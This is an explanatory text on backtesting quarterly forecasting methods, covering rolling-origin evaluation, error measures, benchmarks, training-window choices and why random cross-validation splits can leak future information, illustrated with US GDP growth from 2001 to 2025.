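# Rolling-origin evaluation and leakage-free features in quarterly forecasting

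## What does it mean to test a quarterly forecasting method on the past?

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a country's output in each quarter. Forecasting means estimating later values of the series from information available earlier. Nobody can check a forecast of next year's growth today, so forecasters usually judge a method by its record on past data. They choose a date some years back, withhold everything that became known after it, use the method to forecast the quarters that followed, and compare its forecasts with the figures that statisticians eventually published. Practitioners call this backtesting or out-of-sample evaluation.

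The date at which the forecast is made is the forecast origin. The horizon, written h, is how many quarters after the origin the forecast quarter lies: standing at the end of 2015, a forecast for the first quarter of 2016 has h = 1 and a forecast for the last quarter of 2016 has h = 4. The target is the quantity to forecast, and the features are the numbers, computed from data available at the origin, that the method takes as inputs. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, put all of this into one line:

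ŷₜ₊ₕ = g(Xₜ, θ)

Here ŷₜ₊ₕ is the forecast for h quarters after the origin t, g is the model with parameters θ, and Xₜ is all the information available up to t. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from ensuring that Xₜ includes nothing that became available after t.

A forecaster uses training data to estimate θ. Most methods also have settings to choose, such as how many past quarters to include, and the forecaster compares the candidates on validation data kept out of the training. Test data are the quarters that influenced neither the estimates nor the choices, so only they give a fair measure of forecast accuracy. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* explains that training data cannot also serve as test data because a model's residuals, the gaps between its fitted values and the training data, don't reliably indicate the size of its true forecast errors. For example,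 a regression with 20 coefficients can fit 20 quarters of data exactly and still forecast the 21st badly.

### From a series to a table of rows

Many statistical and machine-learning methods need a table in which each row pairs some inputs with a known answer. Lagging turns a single series into such a table by using earlier values as inputs. The value one quarter earlier is lag 1, and the value two quarters earlier is lag 2. For example, six quarters of invented growth figures (2, 3, 1, 2, 4 and 3 percent) give four rows to train on and one row to forecast from when the features are two lags and the horizon is one quarter.

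| Target quarter | Lag 2 | Lag 1 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | unknown |

Quarters 1 and 2 are never targets because they do not have two predecessors. With n quarters and p lags there are n − p rows, and each extra quarter of forecast horizon removes one more. At h = 2, the inputs 2 and 3 are paired with the figure for quarter 4 instead of quarter 3, which leaves three rows. Other indicators, such as employment, become extra columns. Neighbouring rows share values, so the 1 from quarter 3 is the target in the first row, lag 1 in the second and lag 2 in the third. This overlap matters later, when deciding whether to assign rows to training and test sets at random.

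Lagged rows are useful only if the past of a series is related to its future. Autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and its own earlier values, measures this relation. An autocorrelation near 1 at lag 1 means a high quarter tends to follow a high quarter. If it is near zero, last quarter's figure doesn't help predict this quarter's, at least with a linear model.

Fitting a model to old rows and applying it to new ones also assumes that the series still behaves as it did, a property called stationarity. *Stationarity and differencing*, a page of Duke University course notes, defines a stationary series as one whose mean, variance and autocorrelation are constant over time. Hewamalage and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the whole distribution of any run of consecutive values is the same wherever the run begins. The level of real GDP (gross domestic product adjusted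 for price changes) meets neither definition, since it has grown for decades. When Hewamalage and colleagues fitted machine-learning models to the raw lags of a steadily rising series, the models had very little capacity to predict values above the range of their training data. Forecasters usually address this by predicting the change from one quarter to the next, or the growth rate, and calculating the level from it if needed. Growth rates are much closer to stationary, though recessions and lasting slowdowns keep them from being entirely so.

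### Measuring the errors

A forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. Suppose that someone had forecast quarters 3 to 6 of the invented series by repeating the previous quarter's figure each time. The forecasts would have been 3, 1, 2 and 4, the actual values were 1, 2, 4 and 3, and the errors are −2, 1, 2 and −1. Their plain average is zero. That average detects bias, a tendency to err in one direction, and is useless as a measure of size because the misses cancel. Two common measures avoid the cancelling:

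RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. For the four errors above, the squared errors are 4, 1, 4 and 1, so the RMSE is √2.5, or about 1.58 percentage points, and the MAE is 1.5. The two measures differ when the errors vary in size. A method with three perfect forecasts and one miss of 6 points also has an MAE of 1.5, but its RMSE is 3. The RMSE is therefore more useful when a single huge miss is worse than several small ones.

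A subtler difference is that the constant forecast that minimises squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, while the one that minimises absolute error is their median. In a series with occasional deep slumps the mean lies below the median, so a method that targets one will score slightly worse on the measure that the other minimises. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers that score every method by MAE but train only their own to minimise it. Both measures are in the units of the target, which is convenient for a single series but makes it hard to compare results across several. For such comparisons, *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* introduced the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a method's errors by the average error of a simple forecast on the training data.

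### Benchmarks

An RMSE of 1.4 points would be excellent for a very volatile series and poor for a stable one, so it is meaningful only in comparison with the RMSE of a benchmark, a simple forecast that a method must beat. The best-known benchmark is the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value at every horizon, as in the example above. For data with a yearly pattern, the seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same quarter of the previous year. For example, its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the figure for the fourth quarter of 2024.

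These forecasts are crude, but for some series they are the best possible. The naive forecast is optimal for a random walk, where each value equals the last one plus unpredictable noise. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that any method with a lower error on such a series got there by luck. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, explains that the seasonal naive forecast is optimal when a value depends only on the one a full seasonal cycle earlier, plus noise. A model with larger errors than the naive forecast did worse than copying a past value, so the test gives no reason to use it.

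The right simple forecast to use as a benchmark depends on the series' autocorrelation. Suppose a stationary series has variance σ² and autocorrelation ρ at lag 1. Always forecasting its long-run mean gives an average squared error of σ². The naive forecast one quarter ahead gives 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller only if ρ is above one half. The historical average is therefore harder to beat than the naive forecast when a series has little correlation from one quarter to the next. In the invented series, forecasting quarters 3 to 6 by the average of all earlier quarters gives an RMSE of about 1.29, against 1.58 for the naive forecast. A model with an RMSE of 1.4 would beat the naive forecast but do worse than the historical average, so a careful evaluation of GDP growth reports both benchmarks.

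Charts are a poor substitute for this comparison. A line of naive forecasts, updated each quarter, is a copy of the actual series shifted by one step. It looks impressively close because the eye notices the small horizontal gap between the lines, but the forecast error is the vertical gap. Simple methods are also useful forecasts in their own right. In *Forecasting*, a review with some 80 contributors, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) describe exponential smoothing (a weighted average that favours recent values) and other simple approaches as quite robust and less prone than complex ones to overfitting (fitting noise in the training data).

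### What is special about quarterly data

Twenty-five years of quarterly data contain only 100 observations, compared with more than 9,000 for daily data. Adding older data helps less than it seems to, because the economy of the 1960s differed from today's in ways that may distort a model's forecasts.

Quarterly series are also seasonal. Shops sell more before Christmas and builders build less in winter. Statistical agencies remove the regular seasonal pattern from many headline series, including GDP growth, so the seasonal naive forecast is a much less useful benchmark for these. For unadjusted data, such as a firm's own sales, a method should at least beat the seasonal naive forecast.

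GDP figures are published late and then revised. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first estimated that GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.4 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, then lowered the estimate to 0.7 percent. More than three months after the quarter ended, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) put it at 0.5 percent. Even that estimate was not necessarily final. According to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*, the September 2026 update reopened for revision every quarter from the first quarter of 2021 through the first quarter of 2026.

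Recessions are rare, but they are often what people most want to forecast. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee dates American recessions, defines one in *Business Cycle Dating* as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. Its *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* lists only four recessions since 1985, with peaks in July 1990, March 2001, December 2007 and February 2020. Four cases provide very little evidence for estimating how the economy behaves in a downturn or for judging whether a method can forecast one.

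### The running example

In the example used throughout, the target is US real GDP growth, seasonally adjusted and at an annual rate, in the 100 quarters from 2001Q1 to 2025Q4. An annual rate is how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the 0.5 percent rate in 2025Q4 corresponds to growth of about 0.1 percent from the previous quarter. The features are GDP growth in the two most recent quarters and the latest values of three indicators: growth in payroll employment, growth in industrial production, and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

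The first training window covers the 60 quarters from 2001Q1 to 2015Q4. With two lags and h = 1 it yields 58 rows, which is enough for a linear regression to estimate six coefficients, one for each feature and a constant. With four lags of growth and four of each indicator, the model would have 17 coefficients and only 56 rows, about three per coefficient. A regression would then fit a good deal of noise, and regularisation, a penalty that keeps the coefficients small, becomes attractive. Any validation data must come out of the same 60 quarters.

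The other 40 quarters, 2016Q1 to 2025Q4, are for testing. The forecaster makes a first forecast from the 2015Q4 window, then repeatedly moves the origin forward a quarter and forecasts again, a procedure called rolling-origin evaluation. By the NBER's quarterly dates, counting a recession from the quarter after the peak through the trough, 11 of the 100 quarters were in recession. Nine of them are in the first training window and two, the first half of 2020, are in the test period, so the test's only evidence about forecasting recessions comes from the pandemic.

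A test on past data must reproduce what the method would have done if someone had run it at the time. More generally, Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, recommends testing methods in the situations in which people will use them, and against reasonable alternatives. For the forecast of 2016Q1, the inputs, estimated coefficients and chosen settings may therefore depend only on information available at the origin. Using later information is leakage, and it usually makes the method look better than it is. Leakage can involve a gap of only a few weeks. A forecast made on 31 December 2015 could not have used GDP growth for 2015Q4, because BEA did not publish that figure until late January 2016.

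A test on past data cannot recreate the forecaster's ignorance of what happened next. Someone who picks three indicators in 2026 already knows which ones fell early in 2008 and which were useless in 2020. Armstrong's safeguards include fixing the criteria in advance and collecting a large sample of forecast errors. Anyone can write down the error measure, the benchmarks and the horizon before running the first forecast. But a large sample isn't available here, because the example has only 40 errors at a horizon of one quarter.

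## How does rolling-origin evaluation work, step by step?

The procedure is a loop. In the running example, quarters are numbered from 1 (2001Q1) to 100 (2025Q4). To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that each figure comes out on the day its quarter ends. Origin 60 is then the end of 2015, when 60 quarters of data are available. To find out how well a regression forecasts one and four quarters ahead, a forecaster does the following.

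1. Set the origin t to 60 and choose the horizons, here h = 1 and h = 4.
2. Compute the features for every quarter up to t, using only figures available at t.
3. For each horizon, build a training table in which each row pairs the features of some quarter s with growth in quarter s + h. Leave out every row whose target quarter is later than t.
4. Fit the model to the table. If the method has settings to choose, choose them with these rows alone.
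5. Put the features of quarter t into the fitted model to get the forecast for quarter t + h.
6. Subtract the forecast from the actual figure and store the error with its origin and horizon. Do the same for the benchmarks.
7. Add 1 to t and go back to step 2, dropping any horizon that would run past quarter 100. Stop when none is left.
8. Compute the RMSE or MAE separately for each horizon.

The last useful origin for horizon h is T − h, where T is the total number of quarters, because there would be no actual figure to compare a later forecast with. If the first window has R quarters, the test yields T − R − h + 1 errors at that horizon. With T = 100 and R = 60, that is 40 errors one quarter ahead and 37 errors four quarters ahead. Clark and McCracken (2011) write the same count as P − τ + 1 in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, where P is the number of quarters after the first window and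 τ is the horizon.

### One origin or many

A fixed-origin evaluation forecasts all 40 remaining quarters once, from origin 60. This also produces 40 errors, but only one per horizon. The slump of early 2020 would appear as two large errors, at horizons of 17 and 18 quarters, and nobody could tell whether the method is generally poor at those horizons or missed only because of the pandemic.

The result also depends heavily on where the origin falls. In the invented series of six quarters (2, 3, 1, 2, 4 and 3 percent), the naive forecast from quarter 2 is 3 percent for each of the four remaining quarters, and its RMSE is 1.22. Moving the origin one quarter later, to quarter 3, changes the naive forecast to 1 percent and raises the RMSE over the remaining quarters to 2.16.

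Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, complained that researchers had paid attention to error measures and the selection of series but had never formally analysed how to run the test itself. Hewamalage and colleagues report two of his requirements: a test should supply enough forecasts at each horizon, and its error measures should not depend on a single phase of the business cycle. For a single series, a test with one origin meets neither requirement. Tashman recommends rolling the origin, re-estimating the coefficients as it moves, and using more than one test period. The running example easily follows the first two recommendations but can do little about the third, since all 40 of its forecasts come from one decade with one recession.

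Outliers and level shifts are another reason to move the origin. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, points out that either one in the test period can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one. The choice of protocol can also change how models rank on real data. Crespi and two co-authors (2026) used 2,350 daily readings of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, from a monitoring station in southern Europe. Under one static split by date, XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, appeared to do well from one to seven days ahead. The ranking reversed under a rolling origin with monthly updates. Because the protocols differ in both updating and the number of origins, the reversal can't be attributed to the origins alone.

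Fixed-origin evaluation is quick to run, and it lets the organisers of a forecasting competition keep the test data secret, which rules out most leakage. Hewamalage and colleagues think one origin per series may be enough when there are thousands of series whose dates differ, but one origin is not enough for a single series of 100 quarters.

### An early example and a tangle of names

Armstrong and Grohman (1972), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting*, were among the first to describe the procedure. They compared three ways of forecasting American air travel: the published judgements of the Federal Aviation Administration, an extrapolation of past growth, and an econometric model based on price, speed, income and population. They first used data up to 1962 to forecast each year from 1963 to 1968. Then they added the actual figure for 1963 and forecast 1964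 to 1968, and repeated this step until only 1968 was left to forecast. This gave 21 forecasts for each method, six of them one year ahead and only one six years ahead.

The average error was 5.8 percent for the econometric model, 19.3 percent for the extrapolation and 28.1 percent for the FAA. Only the FAA made its forecasts at the time. Armstrong and Grohman built the other two methods afterwards, and admitted in a footnote that their forecasts were not strictly made in advance. They argued that, as outsiders to the industry, they knew too little about what had happened since 1962 for it to seriously affect the results. Anyone running such a test today relies on a similar argument that hindsight has done little harm to the results.

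Rolling-origin evaluation has different names in different fields. Machine-learning practitioners and traders often call it walk-forward validation. The statistician Rob Hyndman, in a post on R-bloggers (2011), preferred "time series cross-validation" because he saw it as the natural counterpart of leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds back one observation at a time. People who work with continuous data streams call it prequential evaluation or interleaved test-then-train, since they use each new observation to test the model before training on it. Economists call it a pseudo-out-of-sample exercise, "pseudo" because the forecaster already knows the outcomes.

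### The gap in the training data for longer horizons

Step 3 matters most when the horizon is longer than one quarter. If the target is growth four quarters ahead, the forecaster at origin 60 (the end of 2015) predicts growth in quarter 64 (2016Q4). Each training row needs a target that has already happened, so the latest usable row pairs features from quarter 56 (2014Q4) with growth in quarter 60. The next row's target is growth in quarter 61, which has not yet begun.

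| Origin | Last training row, h = 1 | Forecast, h = 1 | Last training row, h = 4 | Forecast, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (2015Q4) | features 59, target 60 | 61 | features 56, target 60 | 64 |
| 61 (2016Q1) | features 60, target 61 | 62 | features 57, target 61 | 65 |
| 96 (2024Q4) | features 95, target 96 | 97 | features 92, target 96 | 100 |
| 99 (2025Q3) | features 98, target 99 | 100 | features 95, target 99 | none to score |

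Three rows, with features from quarters 57, 58 and 59, therefore lie between the training data and the forecast row and go unused. In general the last admissible row has features dated t − h, and the gap is h − 1 rows wide. Clark and McCracken build it into their formula for least squares. In the notation used so far, the estimate at origin t is the θ that minimises

Σ (yₛ₊ₕ − g(Xₛ, θ))², summed over s = 1, 2, …, t − h

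The gap removes very few rows. With two lags of growth, the table at origin 60 has 55 rows for h = 4 and 58 for h = 1.

The common mistake is to build one table for all 100 quarters, with growth four quarters ahead as the last column, and then train on every row dated before the origin. At origin 60, the training data then include rows 57 to 59, whose targets are growth in the first three quarters of 2016, after the origin. At origin 76, the end of 2019, they include growth for 2020Q1, Q2 and Q3, so a model supposedly fitted before the pandemic would have trained on both the collapse and the rebound. The leak is worse if the target is average growth over the next four quarters. At origin 60, the target of row 59 covers quarters 60 to 63 and the target of the forecast row covers quarters 61 to 64, so three of the four quarters being forecast are already in the training data.

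At h = 1 the gap has zero rows, so the careless cut happens to be correct. Code checked only for one quarter ahead can therefore go wrong without an error message when the horizon changes to four. A simple check is to replace every figure dated after the origin with an absurd value, such as 999, and rerun that origin. If the forecast changes, later data are leaking into it.

To forecast four quarters ahead without a gap, the forecaster can fit a one-quarter model, forecast quarter 61, treat that forecast as data to forecast quarter 62, and so on up to quarter 64. Every training target is then one quarter later than its features. Forecasters call this the iterated method, as opposed to the direct method, which fits a separate model for each horizon. The drawback of the iterated method is that it also needs forecasts of all the model's other inputs, such as employment and interest rates. To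 forecast the inputs to their econometric model, Armstrong and Grohman extended price, speed, income and population at the growth rates of the previous ten years.

### Choosing the window

As the origin moves forward, the training window can expand or keep a fixed length. An expanding window always starts at quarter 1, so it covers quarters 1 to 60 at the first origin and 1 to 99 at the last. A rolling window of 60 quarters drops the oldest quarter each time it adds a new one, so it covers quarters 40 to 99 at the last origin. Rolling-origin evaluation can use either window, even though only one is called "rolling". Economists call the expanding window the "recursive" scheme, as in West and McCracken's *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability* (1995).

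A rolling window gives less precise coefficients than an expanding window. For a linear regression with k coefficients and n rows, errors in the estimated coefficients raise the expected squared forecast error by a fraction of roughly k/n, provided the relationship is stable and n is well above k. The example has six coefficients. At the last one-quarter origin, the expanding window has 97 rows and the rolling window 58, so the expected squared error rises by about 6 and 10 percent respectively, and RMSE by about 3 and 5 percent. A rolling window also drops rare events. From origin 94 (2024Q2) onwards, the 60-quarter window no longer includes the 2008–09 recession, so the pandemic is the only downturn in the training data.

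An expanding window has the opposite weakness, because it keeps training the model on old quarters that may no longer resemble the present. How much that matters depends on whether and how the economy has changed. Hewamalage and colleagues consider the expanding window a good choice for short series. They also mention a window that expands at first and switches to a fixed length once there are enough data. Research on data streams favours sliding windows, but a stream supplies new observations indefinitely, while here there are only 100.

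The length of a rolling window also needs a definition, because it can be counted in quarters or in usable rows. Sixty quarters of data make only 55 usable rows for a four-quarter target. Clark and McCracken's formula defines the length in rows, so at the first origin the window would start before the data begin. Counting in quarters avoids this.

### Refitting or only updating

When a new quarter arrives, the forecaster can re-estimate the model or keep the old coefficients and just feed in the new figures. Tashman calls the first recalibrating and the second updating. West and McCracken's "fixed" scheme is a form of updating. It estimates the coefficients once, on quarters 1 to R, and still uses each later quarter as an input. Despite the similar name, it differs from a fixed origin because the origin moves forward each quarter.

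Refitting the example's six-coefficient regression at each of the 40 origins takes no noticeable time, so there is no reason to avoid it. The decision is harder for large machine-learning models, which, according to Hewamalage and colleagues, usually receive new inputs continually but are retrained only occasionally. Refitting at every origin and retraining occasionally are both legitimate if the test matches what the forecaster will do in real use. If the test refits every quarter but the forecaster then runs the model for three years on frozen coefficients, the test measures the accuracy of a method nobody is using. Armstrong and Grohman recalculated the growth rate in their extrapolation from the latest ten years at each origin, but left the econometric coefficients unchanged because they expected only minor improvements from updating them.

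### The first origin and the step

Clark and McCracken note that the literature offers little guidance on how long the first window should be. A longer window gives better coefficient estimates but leaves fewer forecast errors to judge by. If the example started at quarter 20 instead of 60, it would produce 80 one-quarter errors and include the 2008–09 recession. But the first regressions would have six coefficients and only 18 rows, and by the k/n rule their excess squared error would be a third or more. Part of the measured error would then come from the early models' short training samples, which is no longer a problem for the model used in 2026, with 100 quarters of data.

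Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2015), in *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors*, propose starting to forecast as early as possible and weighting each error according to how uncertain the coefficients were at that origin. This makes sense for short series, though the forecaster also has to justify the weights when the results are close. For a quarterly GDP model, an initial training window of 60 quarters is a reasonable compromise, and the forecaster should choose it before seeing any errors.

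Moving the origin one quarter at a time uses all the data but produces overlapping forecasts. The four-quarter forecasts from origins 60 and 61 both cover quarters 62 to 64, so one surprise in those quarters makes both less accurate. The 37 errors therefore carry less information than 37 independent errors would, which affects any significance test. Some people skip origins to avoid the overlap. *Expanding window approach*, a guide to the R package tscv, uses monthly data and an 18-month horizon and skips 17 origins each time, so no two test periods share a month.

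In the running example, a step of four quarters would be a poor choice because it leaves ten origins, all at the end of a year. Every one-quarter forecast would be for a first quarter, and every two-quarter forecast for a second. The collapse of 2020Q2 would appear only at h = 2, where it would swamp the other nine errors, while the one-quarter errors would look misleadingly small. With a step of one, that quarter appears once at each horizon.

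### Reporting by horizon

Each horizon needs its own RMSE, because a model may beat both benchmarks at h = 1 and lose to the historical average at h = 4. A one-quarter forecast depends mostly on recent momentum, which a four-quarter forecast can hardly use. Pooling all 40 + 39 + 38 + 37 = 154 errors from horizons one to four into a single RMSE would hide this difference. Armstrong and Grohman's averages also give more weight to the short horizons, because those have more errors. When they separated the horizons, they found that the econometric model's lead over the other two methods widened the further ahead the forecast was.

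Errors at different horizons cover different quarters, so comparing them takes some care. The one-quarter errors run from 2016Q1 to 2025Q4, while the four-quarter errors begin in 2016Q4. Svetunkov distinguishes two designs. A constant holdout uses only the origins from which every horizon can be scored, here 60 to 96, which gives 37 errors per horizon. A shrinking holdout, which he suggests for small samples, keeps all 40 origins but has fewer errors at longer horizons. Neither design scores every horizon on exactly the same quarters. To do that, the forecaster would select the errors for quarters 64 to 100 at every horizon, which is easy if step 6 stored the labels.

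### What the software does and does not check

Tashman found in 2000 that few forecasting programs ran out-of-sample tests adequately, but today a few lines of R, a free statistical language, are enough. The function tsCV takes a series and a forecasting function, applies the function to the first quarter, then the first two, and so on, and returns the forecast errors. Its manual page, Hyndman's *Time series cross-validation*, lists arguments for the horizon, the length of a rolling window (without it the window expands) and an initial period to skip. The errors have one column per horizon, and the date on each row is the forecast origin. The error for 2020Q2 at h = 2 is therefore in the row for 2019Q4, so reading the row dates as forecast quarters would place that pandemic error two quarters too early.

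Hyndsight's *Cross-validation for time series* applies rolling-origin evaluation to the Dow Jones share index, using a method that adds the average past change to the last value. Re-estimating that average at every origin gave an RMSE of 22.68. Estimating it once from the whole series gave 22.50, which is slightly too low because each "forecast" then uses later data. The gap is small because the method estimates only one number, and it could be larger for a model with six coefficients fitted to 58 rows.

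The greybox package has a similar function, `ro`, which counts origins back from the end of the series. In the example, with h = 4, the first origin is quarter 60 for either 37 origins with a constant holdout or 40 with a shrinking one. The function can also keep the training length constant.

These functions keep the forecast series in time order but leave most other things to the user. Extra inputs are one weak point. The manual's example for tsCV includes the actual test-period values of the other variables, as does one of Svetunkov's regression examples for ro. In the GDP example, this would mean forecasting 2016Q1 growth with 2016Q1 employment, which nobody had at the end of 2015, so the user has to lag such variables first. The functions also cannot detect that a column holds growth four quarters ahead, so a user who passes in a ready-made table and asks for a one-step test gets no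 gap between the training and test data.

By default, tsCV starts from a single observation and silently returns a missing value wherever the model could not be fitted. Hyndsight's example leaves these missing values out of the average. That is harmless for one method, but when two methods fail at different origins, their RMSEs cover different quarters and are not comparable. A related mistake is possible with fable, another R package. R-bloggers' *Time series cross-validation using fable* uses quarterly Australian beer production from 1956 to mid-2010 and a first window of 12 quarters, which gives 207 training sets. The last contains every quarter of the data, so only 206 have a next quarter to score. Counting the errors at each horizon and comparing the count with T − R − h + 1 catches both problems.

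## When does a random split mislead, and when is it acceptable?

Rolling-origin evaluation produces only 40 one-quarter errors from 100 quarters, and only two of those come from a recession. A random split, usually K-fold cross-validation, produces more of both. In the running example, which has 98 rows at h = 1, a forecaster who sets K = 5 shuffles the rows and deals them into five groups (folds) of 19 or 20. The forecaster then trains the model on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. This gives 98 errors, ten of them from recession quarters. Every model trains on at least 78 rows, compared with 58 at the first rolling origin.

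Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that these gains always have a price. For any way of splitting a series,

α + β ≤ 1 + Λ

where α is the share of the sample in the smallest training set, β is the share that gets tested, and Λ is the largest share that any fold trains on even though it comes after one of the fold's own test points. The reason is that a test row early in the series has few rows before it, so it must make do with a small training set or borrow from the future. An expanding window that starts at quarter 60 has α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and Λ = 0, which is the most anyone can get without later data. Five-fold cross-validation has α = 0.8 and β = 1, so Λ has to be at least 0.8.

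Training on later rows would be harmless, and a random split valid, if the rows were independent draws from an unchanging process, because their order would then carry no information. Quarterly data don't meet these conditions because neighbouring rows share information, a model's errors can be serially correlated, and the economy changes.

### Overlapping targets

If the target is average growth over the next four quarters, adjacent rows have targets with three quarters in common, and a random split scatters such rows across the training and test sets. Even if growth in each quarter were independent of growth in every other, so that no feature could help to forecast it, targets d rows apart would have a correlation of

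(4 − d) / 4, for d = 1, 2 or 3

and zero from four rows on. Adjacent targets therefore have a correlation of 0.75.

With two lags, the table has 95 rows, which makes five folds of 19. Each neighbour of a test row has about a 20 percent chance of being in the same fold, so both are in it about 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). About 96 percent of test rows therefore have at least one adjacent row in the training data, and about 64 percent have both.

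The average of the two neighbouring targets explains 75 percent of the variance of the one in between. On a series that nobody can forecast, a method that averaged the neighbours would therefore have half the RMSE of always predicting the long-run mean. A real forecaster cannot do this, because neither neighbour's target is complete at the forecast origin.

More flexible models can gain more from a random split. A linear regression with six coefficients gains little because it cannot memorise individual rows. If adjacent quarters have similar features, a deep decision tree can gain a great deal, and so can a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the target of the training row with the most similar features. Adjacent quarters are partly similar in the running example because the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates moves slowly, so similar values often come from nearby dates.

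Li tested random splits on pure noise, using 3,000 independent random numbers. A nearest-neighbour model forecast the sum of the next 20 values from four weighted averages of past values, so the true correlation between forecast and outcome was zero. Averaged over eight runs, shuffled five-fold cross-validation reported a correlation of 0.32. Five-fold cross-validation with unshuffled blocks reported 0.004, although it trained on just as much later data. Li then removed the training rows closest to each test row. The false correlation was 0.34 with none removed, 0.134 with two removed on each side, 0.04 with six, and about zero from 16 on. The false correlation depends on how close the later data are to the test row and hardly on how much later data there is.

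### Correlated errors

At h = 1 the targets no longer overlap, and the case against a random split is weaker. To see what is left of it, write the actual value as y = μ + ε, where μ is the part that the best possible forecast would get right and ε is the remaining surprise. Let μ̃ be the forecast for a test row from a model trained on the other rows. The squared error in the test is then

(y − μ̃)² = ε² + 2(μ − μ̃)ε + (μ − μ̃)²

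The first term is the same for every model, and the last measures how far the model is from the best forecast, which is what the forecaster wants to know. The middle term should average zero, and it does if μ̃ is unrelated to ε. If the model lacks a variable, such as the oil price, that held growth down for several quarters in a row, its errors in those quarters all have the same sign. Training on the quarters around the test row then pulls μ̃ towards the test row's surprise, so the middle term becomes negative on average and the measured error is too small.

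In *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) defend K-fold cross-validation for cases where this does not happen. The model must be purely autoregressive, with only past values of the target as features, and its errors must be uncorrelated. Schnaubelt (2019) notes in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* that the argument also assumes a stationary series. Bergmeir and colleagues point out that uncorrelated errors are common in machine learning because a model with many lags often contains a better, smaller model. Too many lags are therefore safer than too few. A Ljung–Box test, which checks several autocorrelations of the residuals at once, can reveal that a model has too few lags, but with 98 rows it will miss mild cases.

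They also ran simulations in which K-fold estimated the error more accurately than a test on the end of the series. Bergmeir and Benítez, in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, had earlier found no practical harm from cross-validation on stationary data. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, object that such comparisons favour cross-validation because they average its results over many folds but test the alternative on a single split at the end of the series. The objection is fair for the same reasons that a single origin is a poor test.

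The running example does not meet the conditions. Its model is not purely autoregressive because it also uses employment, industrial production and interest rates, and a growth series that includes the second quarter of 2020 is hard to call stationary. The condition on errors also tends to fail at longer horizons, even for a correct model. Four-quarter forecasts from neighbouring origins miss many of the same shocks, so their errors are similar if growth is autocorrelated. The defence of random splits therefore covers, at best, a one-quarter model that uses only lags of growth.

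Cross-validation can still work for models with outside variables, but strong serial dependence makes it less reliable for choosing between them. In *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023) simulated autoregressions with outside variables and used ten-fold cross-validation to choose between two models, each with one lag too few. Over 500 simulations, scoring the test points one at a time selected the worse model more often as serial dependence grew. Scoring each group of test points jointly, as one multivariate forecast, was hardly affected. Cooper and colleagues recommend joint scoring when dependence is strong, though it is harder to program.

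### Lusompa's objection

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that cross-validation is biased even when the errors are uncorrelated. Lusompa, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, takes the simplest autoregression,

yᵢ = ρyᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ

and assumes that the forecaster has chosen exactly this model and that past errors do not help to predict the next one. The forecaster leaves out row i, estimates ρ from all the other rows and computes the forecast μ̃₋ᵢ. Leaving out the row does not remove εᵢ from the training data, however. It is part of yᵢ, which is the feature in row i + 1, and through yᵢ it affects every later value of the series. The estimate of ρ therefore depends on εᵢ, and so does the forecast. The average of their product, E(μ̃₋ᵢεᵢ), should be zero for cross-validation to be unbiased, and in a finite sample it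 generally isn't. The exception is the last row, where all the training data are earlier than the test point. Every forecast in a rolling-origin evaluation is in that position.

The bias disappears as the sample grows, but Lusompa does not say how large it is at any given sample size, so the note does not show that 98 rows are too few. One surprise out of 98 moves the estimate of a single coefficient only slightly, so the bias is probably minor for a model this small. A bigger concern is that the bias can differ between candidate models, so cross-validation could choose the wrong one when two perform similarly. Lusompa suggests block methods for anyone worried about this.

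### Learning from later conditions

A random split can also mislead when average growth changes, even without overlap or correlated errors. Suppose that average growth falls permanently from 3 percent to 2 percent after quarter 60, and that the method forecasts the historical average. In a random split of 100 quarters, the average of the training rows is about 2.6 percent whichever fold is held out. That is 0.4 points too low for the first 60 quarters and 0.6 points too high for the other 40, which adds 0.24 to the mean squared error. In a rolling-origin evaluation, the first forecast after the fall is 3 percent, a full point too high, and the forecasts come down only slowly as new quarters arrive. This adds about 0.6 to the mean squared error over the 40 origins. The random split looks better because it trains on later quarters, so that even its forecasts for 2010 allow for a slowdown that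 began in 2016.

The pandemic has a similar effect on the coefficients. In a random split, a fold that tests on 2008Q4 will probably train on 2020Q3, when growth rebounded right after the worst quarter in the sample. That rebound then affects the coefficient on last quarter's growth, which the model uses to "forecast" 2008Q4. The model is filling a gap using data from both sides of the missing quarter, rather than forecasting. Li comments that such tests show whether this kind of model could have fitted that era, whereas a forecaster wants to know whether anyone could have used it to forecast at the time.

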